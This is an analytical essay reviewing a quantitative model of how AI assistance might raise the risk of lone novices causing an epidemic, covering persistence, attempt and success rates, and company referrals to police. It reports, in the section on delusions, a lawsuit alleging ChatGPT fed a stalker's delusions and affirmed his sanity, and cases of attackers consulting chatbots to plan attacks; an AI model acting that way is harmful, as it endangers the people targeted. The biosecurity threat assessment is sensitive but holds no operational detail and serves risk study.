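In the Maryland records, most people who look beyond guns and bombs choose chemicals or toxins, which are simpler than a virus. Righetti notes that even Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, gave up on biological agents after several failures and made nerve gas instead. A novice working alone would probably be at least as tempted to switch.

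However, terrorists do not always prefer easy methods. *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, by the essayist Gwern, describes most of them as impulsive and badly prepared, yet drawn to exotic and difficult attacks, including bombings. The most common number of casualties in a terrorist attack is close to zero, while easier and deadlier methods go unused. Gwern takes this as a sign that terrorists are stupid or that killing is not what matters most to them. Gwern's *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* argues that terrorism is mostly a way of finding status and belonging. Better ways to kill would make little difference to people who join a group for company.

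That is a good reason to think that few terrorists are motivated novices, but it is weaker evidence about the few who are, because they do want to kill on a mass scale. Righetti mentions that someone could even choose an epidemic weapon because its novelty would shock people and attract coverage. Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors' actions with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons tended to get better media coverage than those of formal organisations.

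The drawbacks Amodei lists also matter more to some people than to others. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State avoided contagious weapons, perhaps because of the danger to their own side. But the risk of infection is unlikely to deter a loner who expects to die, as some mass shooters do.

The September 11 attacks are the usual counterexample to the idea that terrorists avoid anything difficult or new. Righetti quotes the official commission, which said al-Qaeda was sceptical at first about using several aircraft as weapons because of the plan's "scale and complexity". Al-Qaeda went ahead anyway, so a method can be unprecedented and still appeal to terrorists. The hijackers, however, had little in common with the disturbed loners whose patience is in doubt. They belonged to an organisation that picked their targets and spent around $900,000 in today's money on the plot. The attacks show that people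 who want to kill thousands can be patient, but they don't show that such people would choose a contagious weapon.

The point about military-style fantasies concerns fashion as well as usefulness. Amodei observes that serial killing was very common in the 1970s and 1980s, and that mass shootings became more common as it declined. He thinks murderers were copying one another and that new technology did not cause the change. He cites no research for this, and DNA testing may be part of the explanation, because a killer caught sooner has less time to kill again. If he is right about the copying, the popularity of guns among today's loners is poor protection, since tastes could change within a decade or two. But killers could also ignore an available method for years, which would fit Amodei's bet that nobody will carry out a biological attack the moment it becomes widely possible.

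### How long people keep trying

Righetti estimates what share of the people who have put in one month of effort would put in more. In his central estimate, the share halves each time the number of months doubles. The share still trying after *t* months is *t*^(−*k*), where *k* is 1 in the central estimate and has a 90 per cent range from 0.5 to 1.55. The table compares his estimate with his main sources on terrorists.

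| Months of effort | Righetti's estimate (90% range) | 13 plots with unconventional weapons | Plots by lone actors, mostly with explosives | Survey medians, experts and superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% (20 to 60%) | At least 46% | At least 67% | 50% and 50% |
| 6 | 16% (7 to 40%) | At least 38% | At least 33% | 20% and 25% |
| 12 | 8% (2 to 30%) | At least 23% | At least 7% | 8% and 8% |
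| 24 | 4% (1 to 20%) | At least 8% | At least 7% | Not given |

On this curve, people become less likely to quit the longer they have been trying. Half of those who try for a month quit before the end of the second, but half of those who try for a year continue for another year. If half of the remaining people quit every month instead, fewer than one in 2,000 would last a year. Righetti stops at two years because a graduate who has spent longer learning laboratory biology is no longer clearly a novice.

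The evidence for the curve is weak. Rose Hadshar, who also reviewed past biological cases for Righetti, used public reports to judge how long each plot lasted. Only six of the 13 plots with unconventional weapons lasted three months and three lasted a year, so a different judgement about one plot would change the share by nearly eight percentage points. Righetti says there were 14 plots by lone actors, but the percentages fit 15 better.

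Righetti treats the shares as minimums because many plots in both groups ended in arrest, and nobody knows how long those plotters would otherwise have continued. But the records also miss most abandoned plots, which makes plotters look more patient than they are. He cannot tell which error is larger.

He also uses a dataset by Gill and colleagues that records how lone attackers in North America and Europe prepared. Most of these attackers used guns or explosives. About half did something comparable to training with firearms for the attack, and about a quarter did something comparable to raising money. Righetti sorts the activities into three levels by how much effort they seem to involve, and finds that roughly 80 per cent of attackers reached the lowest level, 40 per cent the middle and 20 per cent the highest. He then matches these levels to one, two and four months of work, with a question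 mark after each.

The halving comes from the data, but the time doubles only because of the labels he chose. If he had chosen one, three and nine months, the same percentages would have left about 21 per cent of people still trying after a year instead of 8 per cent. This source is therefore weak evidence of how quickly people give up.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts directly how long lone actors would work on a biological weapon, which is an advantage of its survey. Righetti's appendix gives the median answer for three months as 50 per cent, but his main text gives about 35 per cent, and he doesn't explain the difference. The experts' answers for a year ranged from 2 to 27 per cent, and these experts don't specialise in the patience or motives of would-be mass killers.

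As a check, Righetti looks at how long people stick with ordinary commitments. In a dieting study, 71 per cent of participants were still taking part after three months and 44 per cent after six. Among people who made New Year's resolutions, 49 per cent said they were keeping them after six months and 48 per cent after a year. Almost nobody who had lasted six months gave up in the next six, whereas on Righetti's curve half of them would have. In online courses, the share who finished fell from 64 per cent for a three-month course to 9 per cent for a six-month one. These figures confirm that many people abandon long projects, but none of the people studied risked prison or had to keep the project secret.

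Righetti reports that curves of this kind fit all his sources fairly well and most of them very well. This is weaker evidence for the curves than it sounds, because the sources in his appendix table have only two to four points each and the share of people still trying can only fall. Many other falling curves would fit about as well but could give very different estimates of how many people keep trying for a year or more, and those people matter most for the risk.

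It is also unclear whether the months measure calendar time or effort. In one study that Righetti cites, 80 per cent of American lone attackers went more than a year between their first preparations and their arrest, while his curve has only 8 per cent lasting a year. The study measured calendar time, but the curve is meant to measure effort, and someone can plan an attack for a year while doing only a few weeks' work. Hadshar's estimates may have the same problem, since a news report is more likely to mention when a plot began than how many hours the plotter spent on it.

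Persistence probably also differs between people. Righetti applies the same curve to biologists and novices, though he suspects biologists might try for longer because they expect to succeed. He also cites research finding that lone attackers who are more independent plan for longer and seek more destructive weapons. If so, people who choose a pathogen could be more patient than the average attacker.

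A novice whose experiments keep failing is likely to quit sooner than one who can see progress. A model that helped with each failure might therefore keep people going longer, though one that gave confident but wrong advice might make them give up earlier. The people in the records of past plots all had little or no such help.

### What a faster method would change

Patience matters so much today because novices who stop early have almost no chance of success. In the survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of making a virus was 0.8 per cent after three months of effort, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after twelve. Righetti combines these estimates with the survey's answers on persistence and finds that those who keep trying for at least six months account for 85 per cent of novices' total chance of success, and those who keep trying for at least a year account for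 63 per cent.

The table repeats the calculation with his own persistence curve, for an imaginary 100,000 graduates who each persist for at least a month. Each person's chance of success is the one for the shortest time in their row, and is taken to be zero before three months.

| How long they keep going | People | Chance of making a virus | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to three months | 68,000 | 0 | 0 |
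| Three to six months | 16,000 | 0.8% | 128 |
| Six months to a year | 8,000 | 3.5% | 280 |
| A year or more | 8,000 | 7% | 560 |

This gives 968 successes, or just under 1 per cent. People who spend at least six months account for 87 per cent of them, and people who spend at least a year for 58 per cent, both close to Righetti's figures. More than two-thirds of those who start stop too soon to succeed. Impatience therefore seems to be a considerable protection at present, and Amodei is too dismissive in calling it "flimsy".

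AI could also weaken this protection directly. Suppose a model cut the time needed from twelve months to three. On Righetti's curve, 32 per cent of those who give a month would then last long enough, up from 8 per cent. That is four times as many people, before counting any gain in skill. The curve is uncertain, and over Righetti's range for *k* the increase could be anywhere from twofold to nearly ninefold. Nobody has measured such an effect for any model.

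The largest multiple comes from the steepest curve, on which people give up fastest. If hardly anyone can last a year, many times more people can last the three months that a faster method takes. A sceptic who argues that disturbed people are too impatient should therefore pay close attention to how much time a model saves. The number of people added is less uncertain than the multiple. For every 100 who keep at it for a month, the faster method would add about 29 on the shallowest curve, 25 on the central one and 16 on the steepest.

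A smaller saving, from twelve months to nine, would increase the number who last long enough by only a third. Righetti concludes that a model would have to get novices through the work within three to six months to make a large difference, which he considers a comparatively high bar. Some other parts of an attempt, such as saving up the money, would take just as long even if the laboratory work went faster.

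The number of successes might also rise less than the number of people who last long enough. A faster method adds people who would otherwise have quit between three months and a year. They may be less careful or less able than those who would have carried on, and perhaps that is why they would have quit.

The same figures give a rough test of Amodei's claim that the motive only has to materialize once. If just under 1 per cent of novices who spend a month trying succeed, about a hundred people with the motive would have to spend that month for one of them to make a virus. Allowing for the police, or for a virus that fails to spread, would raise that number. If a model let novices do everything four times as fast, about one in 25 would succeed, so about 25 people would still have to try. The survey's success rates are guesses from 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so both numbers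 could already be too high. But one person with the motive would be enough if a model made success almost certain within the first month, before most people had given up.

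## Whether their number will grow

All the estimates so far are based on past behaviour or experts' impressions of it, but violent behaviour changes. According to figures Righetti cites, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Individuals inspired by a movement but with no ties to any group carried out about half of them. A forecast based on the earlier rate would have been too low by a factor of at least three.

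A threefold rise in attempts to cause an epidemic would be hard to notice, because Righetti's range for the attempt rate among science graduates spans a factor of 100. But the rise could be much larger if many people who want to cause an epidemic have held back only because they expected to fail. Righetti assumes that AI able to coach a novice through the work would double the attempt rate for everyone except trained biologists, which is a modest increase if that group is large.

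### Imitation and waves

Terrorists' motives and the weapons they prefer change with events. Righetti thinks that few people may consider causing an epidemic today, but that more might after heavy news coverage or a first attack that others wanted to copy. Reports of a dangerous new virus might even prompt several attempts at once.

He compares this with suicides and public shootings, which some studies suggest become more common after media reports of them. Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated in 2015 that each American mass killing with firearms led to at least 0.3 more, and that the raised risk lasted about 13 days. If each of those led to another 0.3, and so on, each original killing would result in a total of 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …, or about 1.4 killings, an increase of some 40 per cent. Imitation would multiply the number many times over only if each killing led to nearly one more. Adam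 Lankford and Sara Tomek, among others, have argued that the clustering of mass killings in time could be due to chance.

An effect that fades within two weeks would also matter less for pathogen attacks than for shootings. Someone who already owns a rifle can copy an attack the following weekend, but someone who wants to copy an epidemic has to stay interested for months, and most people who start would probably give up. No lone actor has caused an epidemic yet, so they also have nobody to copy. A first success would get far more coverage than any shooting, and we cannot predict from past rates what would follow it.

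COVID-19 partly tested whether publicity is enough to draw terrorists to biological weapons, since it showed everyone how much harm a virus can do. RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* nevertheless judged it unlikely, though "not zero", that Islamic State or al-Qaeda would pursue biological weapons, because of the difficulties and the easier alternatives they had. Righetti takes the RAND research to mean that the pandemic did not make biological weapons more prominent for either group. *Going Viral*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, is less definite and calls the implications for bioterrorism "complex and contingent".

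Both groups already had reasons to avoid contagious weapons, so their behavior is weak evidence about a loner who has no one he wants to protect. The Maryland database also covers individuals, and it records no biological attack since 2011 that used anything other than a toxin, so the pandemic does not seem to have set off a wave of attacks by individuals either. However, COVID-19 drew attention to epidemics without making them any easier to cause. Difficulty is one of RAND's two explanations for the lack of interest, and it is the one that AI could weaken.

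A new wave of terrorism may already have begun. The security firm Recorded Future judges in *Iran War's Secondary Effects Shape 2026 US Violent Extremism* that the threat from homegrown extremists in the United States is very likely at its most severe since the mid-2010s. The firm considers Islamic State supporters the most likely of these extremists to attempt a mass-casualty attack. But most jihadists want their own side to survive, so a jihadist wave would probably add few motivated novices, though a movement that hated everybody could add more.

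### Nihilistic violent extremism

The FBI now has a category, nihilistic violent extremism, for people with such a hatred. Klippenstein's *Pre-Teen Terrorists* quotes the FBI's definition, which covers people who hate society as a whole and want to make it collapse by spreading "indiscriminate chaos, destruction, and social instability". At least by this definition, their motive is closer to a motivated novice's than any in the older categories of terrorism.

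Official case numbers are rising fast. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told the Senate in September 2025 that "a large chunk" of the bureau's 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations were nihilistic cases (Phillips, 2025, *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*). He also said that the number of cases opened was up 300 per cent on the same period a year earlier, but he gave no separate total for nihilistic cases.

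Better figures exist for 764, the largest network in the category. The FBI had opened 250 investigations tied to it by May 2025 (Levine, Thomas and Bruggeman, 2025, *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'*). The Washington Times (2026) reported investigations of more than 350 individuals in February 2026. Later that year, *The Void That Recruits*, an article by Alvarez for an organisation that helps people leave extremist groups, reported more than 450 investigations. That would be a rise of about 80 per cent, although the sources count slightly different things.

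The figures for arrests are harder to believe. The Daily Wire's *FBI sees dramatic increase in arrests of nihilistic violent extremism individuals* reported a 490 per cent increase in the 2025 fiscal year, counting state, federal and foreign arrests that resulted from the FBI's work. The Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in 'nihilistic violent extremism' arrests this year* says that most of these cases involve 764, but that arrests related to 764 rose by only 20 per cent. If both increases cover the same period, total arrests rose 5.9-fold and 764 arrests 1.2-fold, so 764 could account for at most about a fifth of the new total, not most of it. Perhaps the periods differ, or perhaps agents began to put other kinds of case in the category, which would raise the count even if people's behaviour had not changed.

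Most of what 764 does has little to do with mass killing. *Prosecuting 764*, by Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues, cites a March 2026 open letter from the FBI that describes members coercing children into making sexual images, harming themselves or animals, and in some cases killing themselves. This cruelty is aimed at one victim at a time. The head of the FBI's Boston office called the perpetrators "juvenile predators", and few teenagers have the tens of thousands of dollars that trying to build a pathogen would probably cost.

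However, the estimate depends heavily on who is in this group. Righetti's rates imply two to three serious attempts a year in the United States. If one in 100 of the roughly 450 people under investigation made such an attempt each year, they alone would account for four or five. If one in 10,000 did, they would account for about one every 22 years. The FBI could narrow this range much further by publishing how many of its nihilistic cases involved a plan to kill many strangers, and how many involved any interest in a pathogen.

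### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Some recent attackers used chatbots. Police in Las Vegas said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The FBI said that the man who bombed the Palm Springs fertility clinic that May had also used an AI chat program to prepare. Righetti cites the Palm Springs case as an example of someone with a potentially omnicidal ideology experimenting with AI.

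The case with the largest consequences for AI companies is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. According to DW, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the police, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports the police's confirmation that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

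ChatGPT's contribution is less clear. The shooter had described gun violence to it over several days, and some OpenAI employees saw this as a sign that she might act. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 and, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, alleges that she used ChatGPT to plan the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

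These cases do not show that chatbots make attacks more common. ChatGPT was the fifth most visited website in the world in September 2026, so some attackers would be among its users even if it had no effect on anyone. The public evidence rarely settles whether the attackers could or would have done the same things without it. None of the three attacks involved a pathogen. But the cases do suggest that some people planning violence will tell a chatbot about it. If so, the companies that run chatbots hold evidence nobody had before.

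### What the companies' figures count

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company announced this figure on 30 October without saying how many referrals concerned broad plots, how many led to arrests, or how many users it had drawn them from. OpenAI linked to two examples. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers, which his lawyer denies. The other was a cyberstalking case in Florida. Neither person seems to have wanted mass death.

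OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. More than 200 in a quarter is a rate of over 800 a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times as many. ChatGPT's users are very unlikely to have become that much more violent. A more plausible explanation is that OpenAI lowered its threshold after Tumbler Ridge, since it has said it would now refer an account like the shooter's.

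Mint's account also shows how arbitrary the threshold was. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, staff went through about ten cases to decide which kinds the company should report. The investigators wanted to report far more, while the lawyers put more weight on privacy and on the distress a police visit could cause a young person and their family. The number of referrals from that period therefore depends partly on how this disagreement was settled. OpenAI had reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours using ChatGPT to act out a shooting at his school and uploaded photographs of himself with a gun. As far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone.

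Anthropic has disclosed much less. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two reports to the police within six weeks, one about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Anthropic has not published a threshold for either report, and two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

More detailed reporting is possible. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the American clearing house for such cases between January and June 2026. American law requires companies to make those reports, which gives them a shared definition of what to count, but there is no equivalent for violent intent. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report should appear in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company hasn't promised to include the number of banned accounts or of referrals by country.

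If companies did publish consistent figures, those figures could become the best direct evidence on motivated novices. Police records mostly contain people who got far enough for someone to notice them. A chatbot's logs could also contain people who asked for help and gave up a week later, and people who would never have begun without a chatbot. The logs also cover a worldwide population of known size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company had 500 million users for a year and could recognise every serious request for help starting an epidemic. If it found none, the rule of three would put the upper bound on people making such requests at 0.006 per million users a year. A similar bound for American science graduates required thirty years without a recorded attempt.

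The company could not recognise every serious request, because students, novelists, researchers and curious people ask about the same subjects. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that automated systems may pick up signs of concern without fully capturing a person's intent, and that human reviewers then look at the context. Suppose that 15 of the 500 million users were serious, which is Righetti's rate for science graduates, and that another 50,000 asked alarming questions for harmless reasons. If reviewers caught all 15 but wrongly judged 1 per cent of the others to be dangerous, they would have 515 suspects, of whom only about 3 per cent would be serious.

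This is the same problem that makes opinion polls useless for finding one person in a million, but a company can do more about it than a pollster can. It can read weeks of conversations, see whether someone keeps returning to the subject, and ask the police what they found. The most useful figure would therefore be the number of people whom investigators still considered serious after following up, using the same definition every year. The number of blocked accounts would be much less useful.

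Even that figure would miss some people, and it might count someone with two accounts twice. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company discovered the shooter's other account only after the police had named her. Others may use a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see what they ask. Careful people are more likely to do this as referrals get more publicity, so the count might fall while the danger stayed the same.

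### Delusions and patience

Chatbots might also change how many people want to kill. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* describes a man who considered ChatGPT his best friend and came to believe that his elderly mother was trying to poison him. He killed her and then himself. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports on a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former partner's delusions and told him he was perfectly sane. She also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons" and that the company restored it after a human review. Police later arrested him on charges including making bomb threats.

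Reports like these cannot show whether chatbots cause more violence than they prevent, because the press covers a man who kills his mother after months of talking to ChatGPT but not one whom the chatbot persuades to see a doctor. The Texas teenager's role-play could have been a rehearsal or a way of venting. To measure the overall effect on violence, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use chatbots, or who used models that respond differently to delusions.

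In both accounts, the main target was also someone the man knew, his mother or his former partner. A chatbot would lead to more attempts at an epidemic if it encouraged someone who hated people in general. It might convince a novice with no real prospect of success that he was making progress. Attempts like his would lower the average chance of success, so the risk would grow proportionally less than the number of attempts.

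OpenAI has begun to act on both worries. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* says that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may suspend accounts after several such chats. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI will also limit details of past mass attacks that could "amplify an attacker's notoriety", to discourage imitation. It is too early to know whether either measure works, though banning the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account did not prevent that shooting. Ending a conversation stops the model from encouraging a user, but it also stops the model from calming them down.

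More capable models could have a larger effect by doing the work that most attackers lack the patience for. Amodei expects AI systems that can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on their own, asking questions when they need to. He thinks they may also be able to order materials and control laboratory equipment. A person who would have quit after a few weeks of failure might let such a system carry on, because doing so would take almost no effort.

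People would still need some patience, because laboratory work takes time however fast the planning goes, and few people have access to equipment that a computer can run. If a system worked on a project for weeks, its developer would also have many more chances to notice and stop the project than if someone asked a few separate questions. But the developer has to be watching, and loses those chances if someone runs the system on their own hardware.

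If software did nearly all the work of building a pathogen, a month of effort would no longer be a sensible test of who is dangerous. Even if no one became more murderous, the relevant number would move from the two or three Americans a year implied by Righetti's rates towards the number of people who would use a weapon that took almost no effort. Bostrom guesses that this group is about a hundred times as large, although his figure is a total at one point in time and Righetti's is a yearly count.

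## Putting the estimate together

Righetti combines the six factors already listed to get from an attempt rate to a forecast of epidemics. For each of three groups (wet-lab biology PhDs, science graduates and everyone else), he multiplies the group's size by its attempt rate, its success rate in the laboratory and its success rate against practical obstacles outside the laboratory. He then adds the three results and multiplies the total by the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths.

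### The headcount

Group size times attempt rate gives the number of people who would make an attempt each year.

| Group | People who could afford an attempt | Attempt rate, per million a year | Attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.01 | 2 |
| Total | 220 million | 0.012 | 2.6 |

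About three-quarters of the 2.6 people have no science degree, and nearly all of the 2.6 would fail.

The group sizes are the most reliable numbers in the model. American universities award about 435,000 science and engineering bachelor's degrees a year. Righetti counts 25 years of graduates, rather than the 45 of a working life, because such degrees used to be rarer and skills fade. He assumes that 60 per cent could afford an attempt and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is 22.8 million, which he rounds to 20 million, with a range of 10 to 40 million.

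For biologists, the same steps give about 90,000, and he settles on 150,000 after comparing his figures with private sources. Who counts as an expert is partly a matter of judgment. He includes about 3,000 new American PhDs a year, while the biologist Kevin Esvelt counts a little over 500 who already have all the skills. An estimate that uses the wider group should assume a lower success rate.

All three totals are worldwide, so the calculations above that used them as American totals need correcting. The same steps give an American share of roughly 25,000 biologists, 6.5 million graduates and 48 million others, who would make about two attempts every three years instead of two or three every year. Thirty years without a recorded attempt by an American science graduate therefore cover about 200 million person-years instead of 600 million. The upper bound on their attempt rate rises from 0.005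 to 0.015 per million a year, and the bound for American biologists rises from 0.7 to 4. Righetti's rate for graduates is still twice the corrected bound and would have produced about six attempts by Americans in those thirty years.

At the worldwide headcount of 2.6 a year, there would have been nearly 80 attempts in the past 30 years. The Maryland database contains 13 individuals who pursued a biological agent other than a toxin in about that period, and few of them seem to have wanted an epidemic. Even if all 13 did, the headcount would be right only if five out of six attempts were missing from the record, which is possible for the reasons given earlier.

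### From an attempt to an epidemic

Righetti assumes the biologists have a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in the laboratory, science graduates 1 per cent and everyone else 0.05 per cent. He relied mainly on opinion because nobody had published a trial in which novices attempted the whole job. Twelve experts in an earlier study gave novices a 0 to 5 per cent chance and highly skilled people 55 to 75 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied about 1 per cent for graduates and 11 per cent for biologists, after allowing for how soon people give up. As a rough check, he used error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, which suggested 13 per cent for experts and 0.02 per cent for graduates. His range for graduates is 0.1 to 4 per cent.

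The practical obstacles include getting equipment, keeping a laboratory running and avoiding detection by the police. His comparisons for this factor have very different success rates. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded, and two of the 32 plots against American presidents injured the target. In the Maryland database, 26 per cent of individuals obtained the weapon they wanted.

These figures describe attackers in general, but the model uses the success rate of people who have already made a virus. Reviewers of an early draft pointed out that such people are probably unusually able or determined, so they should also do better than average outside the laboratory. Righetti adjusts for this by judgement, using 65 per cent for the biologists and 26 per cent for the other two groups.

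Among graduates, 0.6 attempts a year would produce 0.006 viruses and about 0.0016 attacks a year. The three groups together would make a virus about once every 60 years and carry out an attack about once every 130.

Righetti estimates that an attack has a 20 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic. He bases this on multiplying judgements of 40, 50 and 80 per cent, though their product is 16 per cent, and he withholds most of his reasoning because it is sensitive. Respondents to the survey split into two groups on this question, one giving low answers and the other high. Righetti's 20 per cent falls between them and may not reflect what either group believes.

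At 20 per cent, the expected rate is about 0.15 per cent a year, or one epidemic in roughly 650 years. His simulation produces the same figure.

For the last factor, deaths, he uses natural epidemics as a guide and assumes an average of 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends heavily on very rare disasters. Most of the distributions he compares have averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but these fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. The top of his range is about half the 20 million deaths he attributes to COVID-19.

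### If a model helps

Righetti then supposes that an AI model raises science graduates' chance of success in the laboratory from 1 to 11 per cent and can also help them plan an attack. He assumes that biologists' chance doubles to 40 per cent and that everyone else's rises to 1 per cent. He also doubles the attempt rate for everyone except the biologists, because people would know that their chances had improved.

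He leaves the success rate outside the laboratory unchanged because he assumes that two effects cancel. Help with planning should raise the rate, but the people who get through the laboratory work only with help would be less able on average than those who manage it without, which should lower it.

The table multiplies his central values before and after the change.

| Group | Laboratory success | Attempts a year | Attacks per thousand years | Share of attacks |
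|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 20% → 40% | 0.05 → 0.05 | 5.9 → 11.7 | 76% → 21% |
| Science graduates | 1% → 11% | 0.6 → 1.2 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 20% → 61% |
| Everyone else | 0.05% → 1% | 2 → 4 | 0.3 → 10.4 | 3% → 18% |
| Total | | 2.6 → 5.2 | 7.7 → 56.4 | |

If a fifth of 56.4 attacks per thousand years cause epidemics, the epidemic rate is 1.13 per cent a year. His simulation gives 1.05 per cent, or about one epidemic every 95 years, which is seven times the baseline.

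Before the change, biologists make less than 2% of the attempts but carry out about three-quarters of the attacks. Afterwards they carry out about a fifth of the attacks, although the number they carry out has doubled. So the experts who worry more about a disgruntled postdoc could be right today, and Amodei could be right about a future in which beginners have a capable model. In Righetti's model, the number of motivated novices hardly affects today's risk, but it determines most of the risk that AI would add.

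He also considers a case in which AI or another technology helps someone find a deadlier virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises slightly further, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths rise almost fourfold because he assumes an average of 10 million deaths per epidemic instead of 2.5 million.

### Where the increase comes from

A laboratory trial with science graduates would measure only one of these changes. The next table adds the changes one at a time.

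| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' laboratory success rises to 40% | 0.58% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and everyone else try twice as often | 1.13% |

The ten-point gain for graduates accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from the assumption that more people would try, for which Righetti has no data. Without that assumption, the risk would rise fourfold to fivefold instead of sevenfold.

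These shares depend on the order of the changes, because their effects multiply. If twice as many graduates and others tried while their chances stayed as poor as they are now, the yearly risk would rise only from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent. The same increase in attempts would add more risk if each attempt had a fair chance of success.

His own tests show the same thing. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if he raises only graduates' laboratory success, to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if he raises only their attempt rate, to one per million. Raising both takes the figure above 100,000.

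Attempts may also rise by more or less than double. In the model, a graduate's chance of succeeding in the laboratory rises elevenfold and an untrained person's twentyfold, so doubling is a fairly weak response. If attempts by these two groups rose tenfold, the risk of an epidemic would reach 4.7 per cent a year. If their attempts did not rise, because nearly everyone who wants an epidemic already tries regardless of the odds, the risk would be 0.68 per cent.

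The starting attempt rates make an even bigger difference. The next table changes only these rates and keeps all the other assumptions, including the doubling.

| Attempt rates | Attempts a year now | Epidemic risk now | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's | 2.6 | 0.15% | 1.1% | 7 times |
| Central answers in the survey | 23.5 | 4.1% | 12% | 3 times |
| Middle estimate from beliefs, for everyone | 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 23 times |
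| Righetti's total, but one rate for everyone | 2.6 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 23 times |

The survey's rates look too high. Combined with Righetti's success rates, they imply about six attacks in the past 30 years, at least one of which would probably have caused an epidemic. An epidemic is much harder to overlook than an abandoned attempt. Building a pathogen was more difficult for much of that time, which weakens the comparison, but the comparison is still a reason to prefer lower rates.

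The last row has the same headcount as the first, but its present risk is less than a sixth as high. The only difference is that the last row assumes biologists are no more likely to try than anyone else. A headcount that does not separate skilled people from unskilled ones is therefore a poor guide to present risk. It is a better guide to the risk after uplift, which the same change in assumption only halves.

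The multiple can also be misleading. AI multiplies the risk by 23 if the estimate from beliefs is right, which adds 0.02 percentage points, and by three if the survey is right, which adds about eight percentage points.

### Three months in a trial and three months alone

Righetti defines the ten-point gain with an imagined trial in which science graduates have three months to do the laboratory work, and the model raises their success rate from 1 to 11 per cent. His main text then applies the same increase to graduates' laboratory success in the risk calculation.

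This seems to assume that every attacker keeps going for three months. The success rate in the risk calculation applies to everyone who puts in at least one month, and on Righetti's own persistence curve only 32 per cent of them reach a third month. The two baselines of 1 per cent match by coincidence. One is the success rate of unaided people who work for three months, which the survey put at 0.8 per cent. The other is an average success rate across people who quit early and people who carry on for much longer.

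If people who quit before three months gain nothing, a ten-point gain in the trial corresponds to a gain of only about 3.2 points among attackers. Graduates' success rate would then rise to 4.2 per cent, and the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise to 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1. Shrinking the other two groups' gains in the same way would lower the risk to 0.5 per cent, about half of Righetti's result.

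That correction may be too large. Someone who worked with a good model for a year might gain far more than ten points, and visible progress might persuade some people not to quit. The trial could also count dropouts as failures, under rules Righetti leaves to an appendix, in which case its result would already include part of the correction. Even so, people drop out of a trial for different reasons than someone working in secret who may go to prison.

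Anyone using a real trial in this way would face the same problem. A trial can measure what people achieve in the time they spend, but because its participants are volunteers, it provides little evidence of how long a would-be mass killer would keep trying.

### A label, a median and a mean

Some of the numbers in Righetti's assessment differ between the summary and the body. His tables also mislabel the success rate outside the laboratory as the share of people who "would still be caught", when the text makes clear that it is the share who would get through. A reader who believed the label would give biologists a 33 per cent chance of getting through and everyone else 67 per cent. By coincidence, this mistake leaves the baseline risk at about 0.15 per cent, so it is easy to miss, but it changes the risk with AI to 2.4 per cent.

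The value for the two less skilled groups also varies, from 26 per cent in the body's tables to 33 per cent in the summary and 50 per cent in a sentence that explains the adjustment for able people. The risk with AI would be about 1.4 per cent a year using 33 per cent, and nearly 2 per cent using 50 per cent. The published result of 1.05 per cent fits a value of 26 per cent best.

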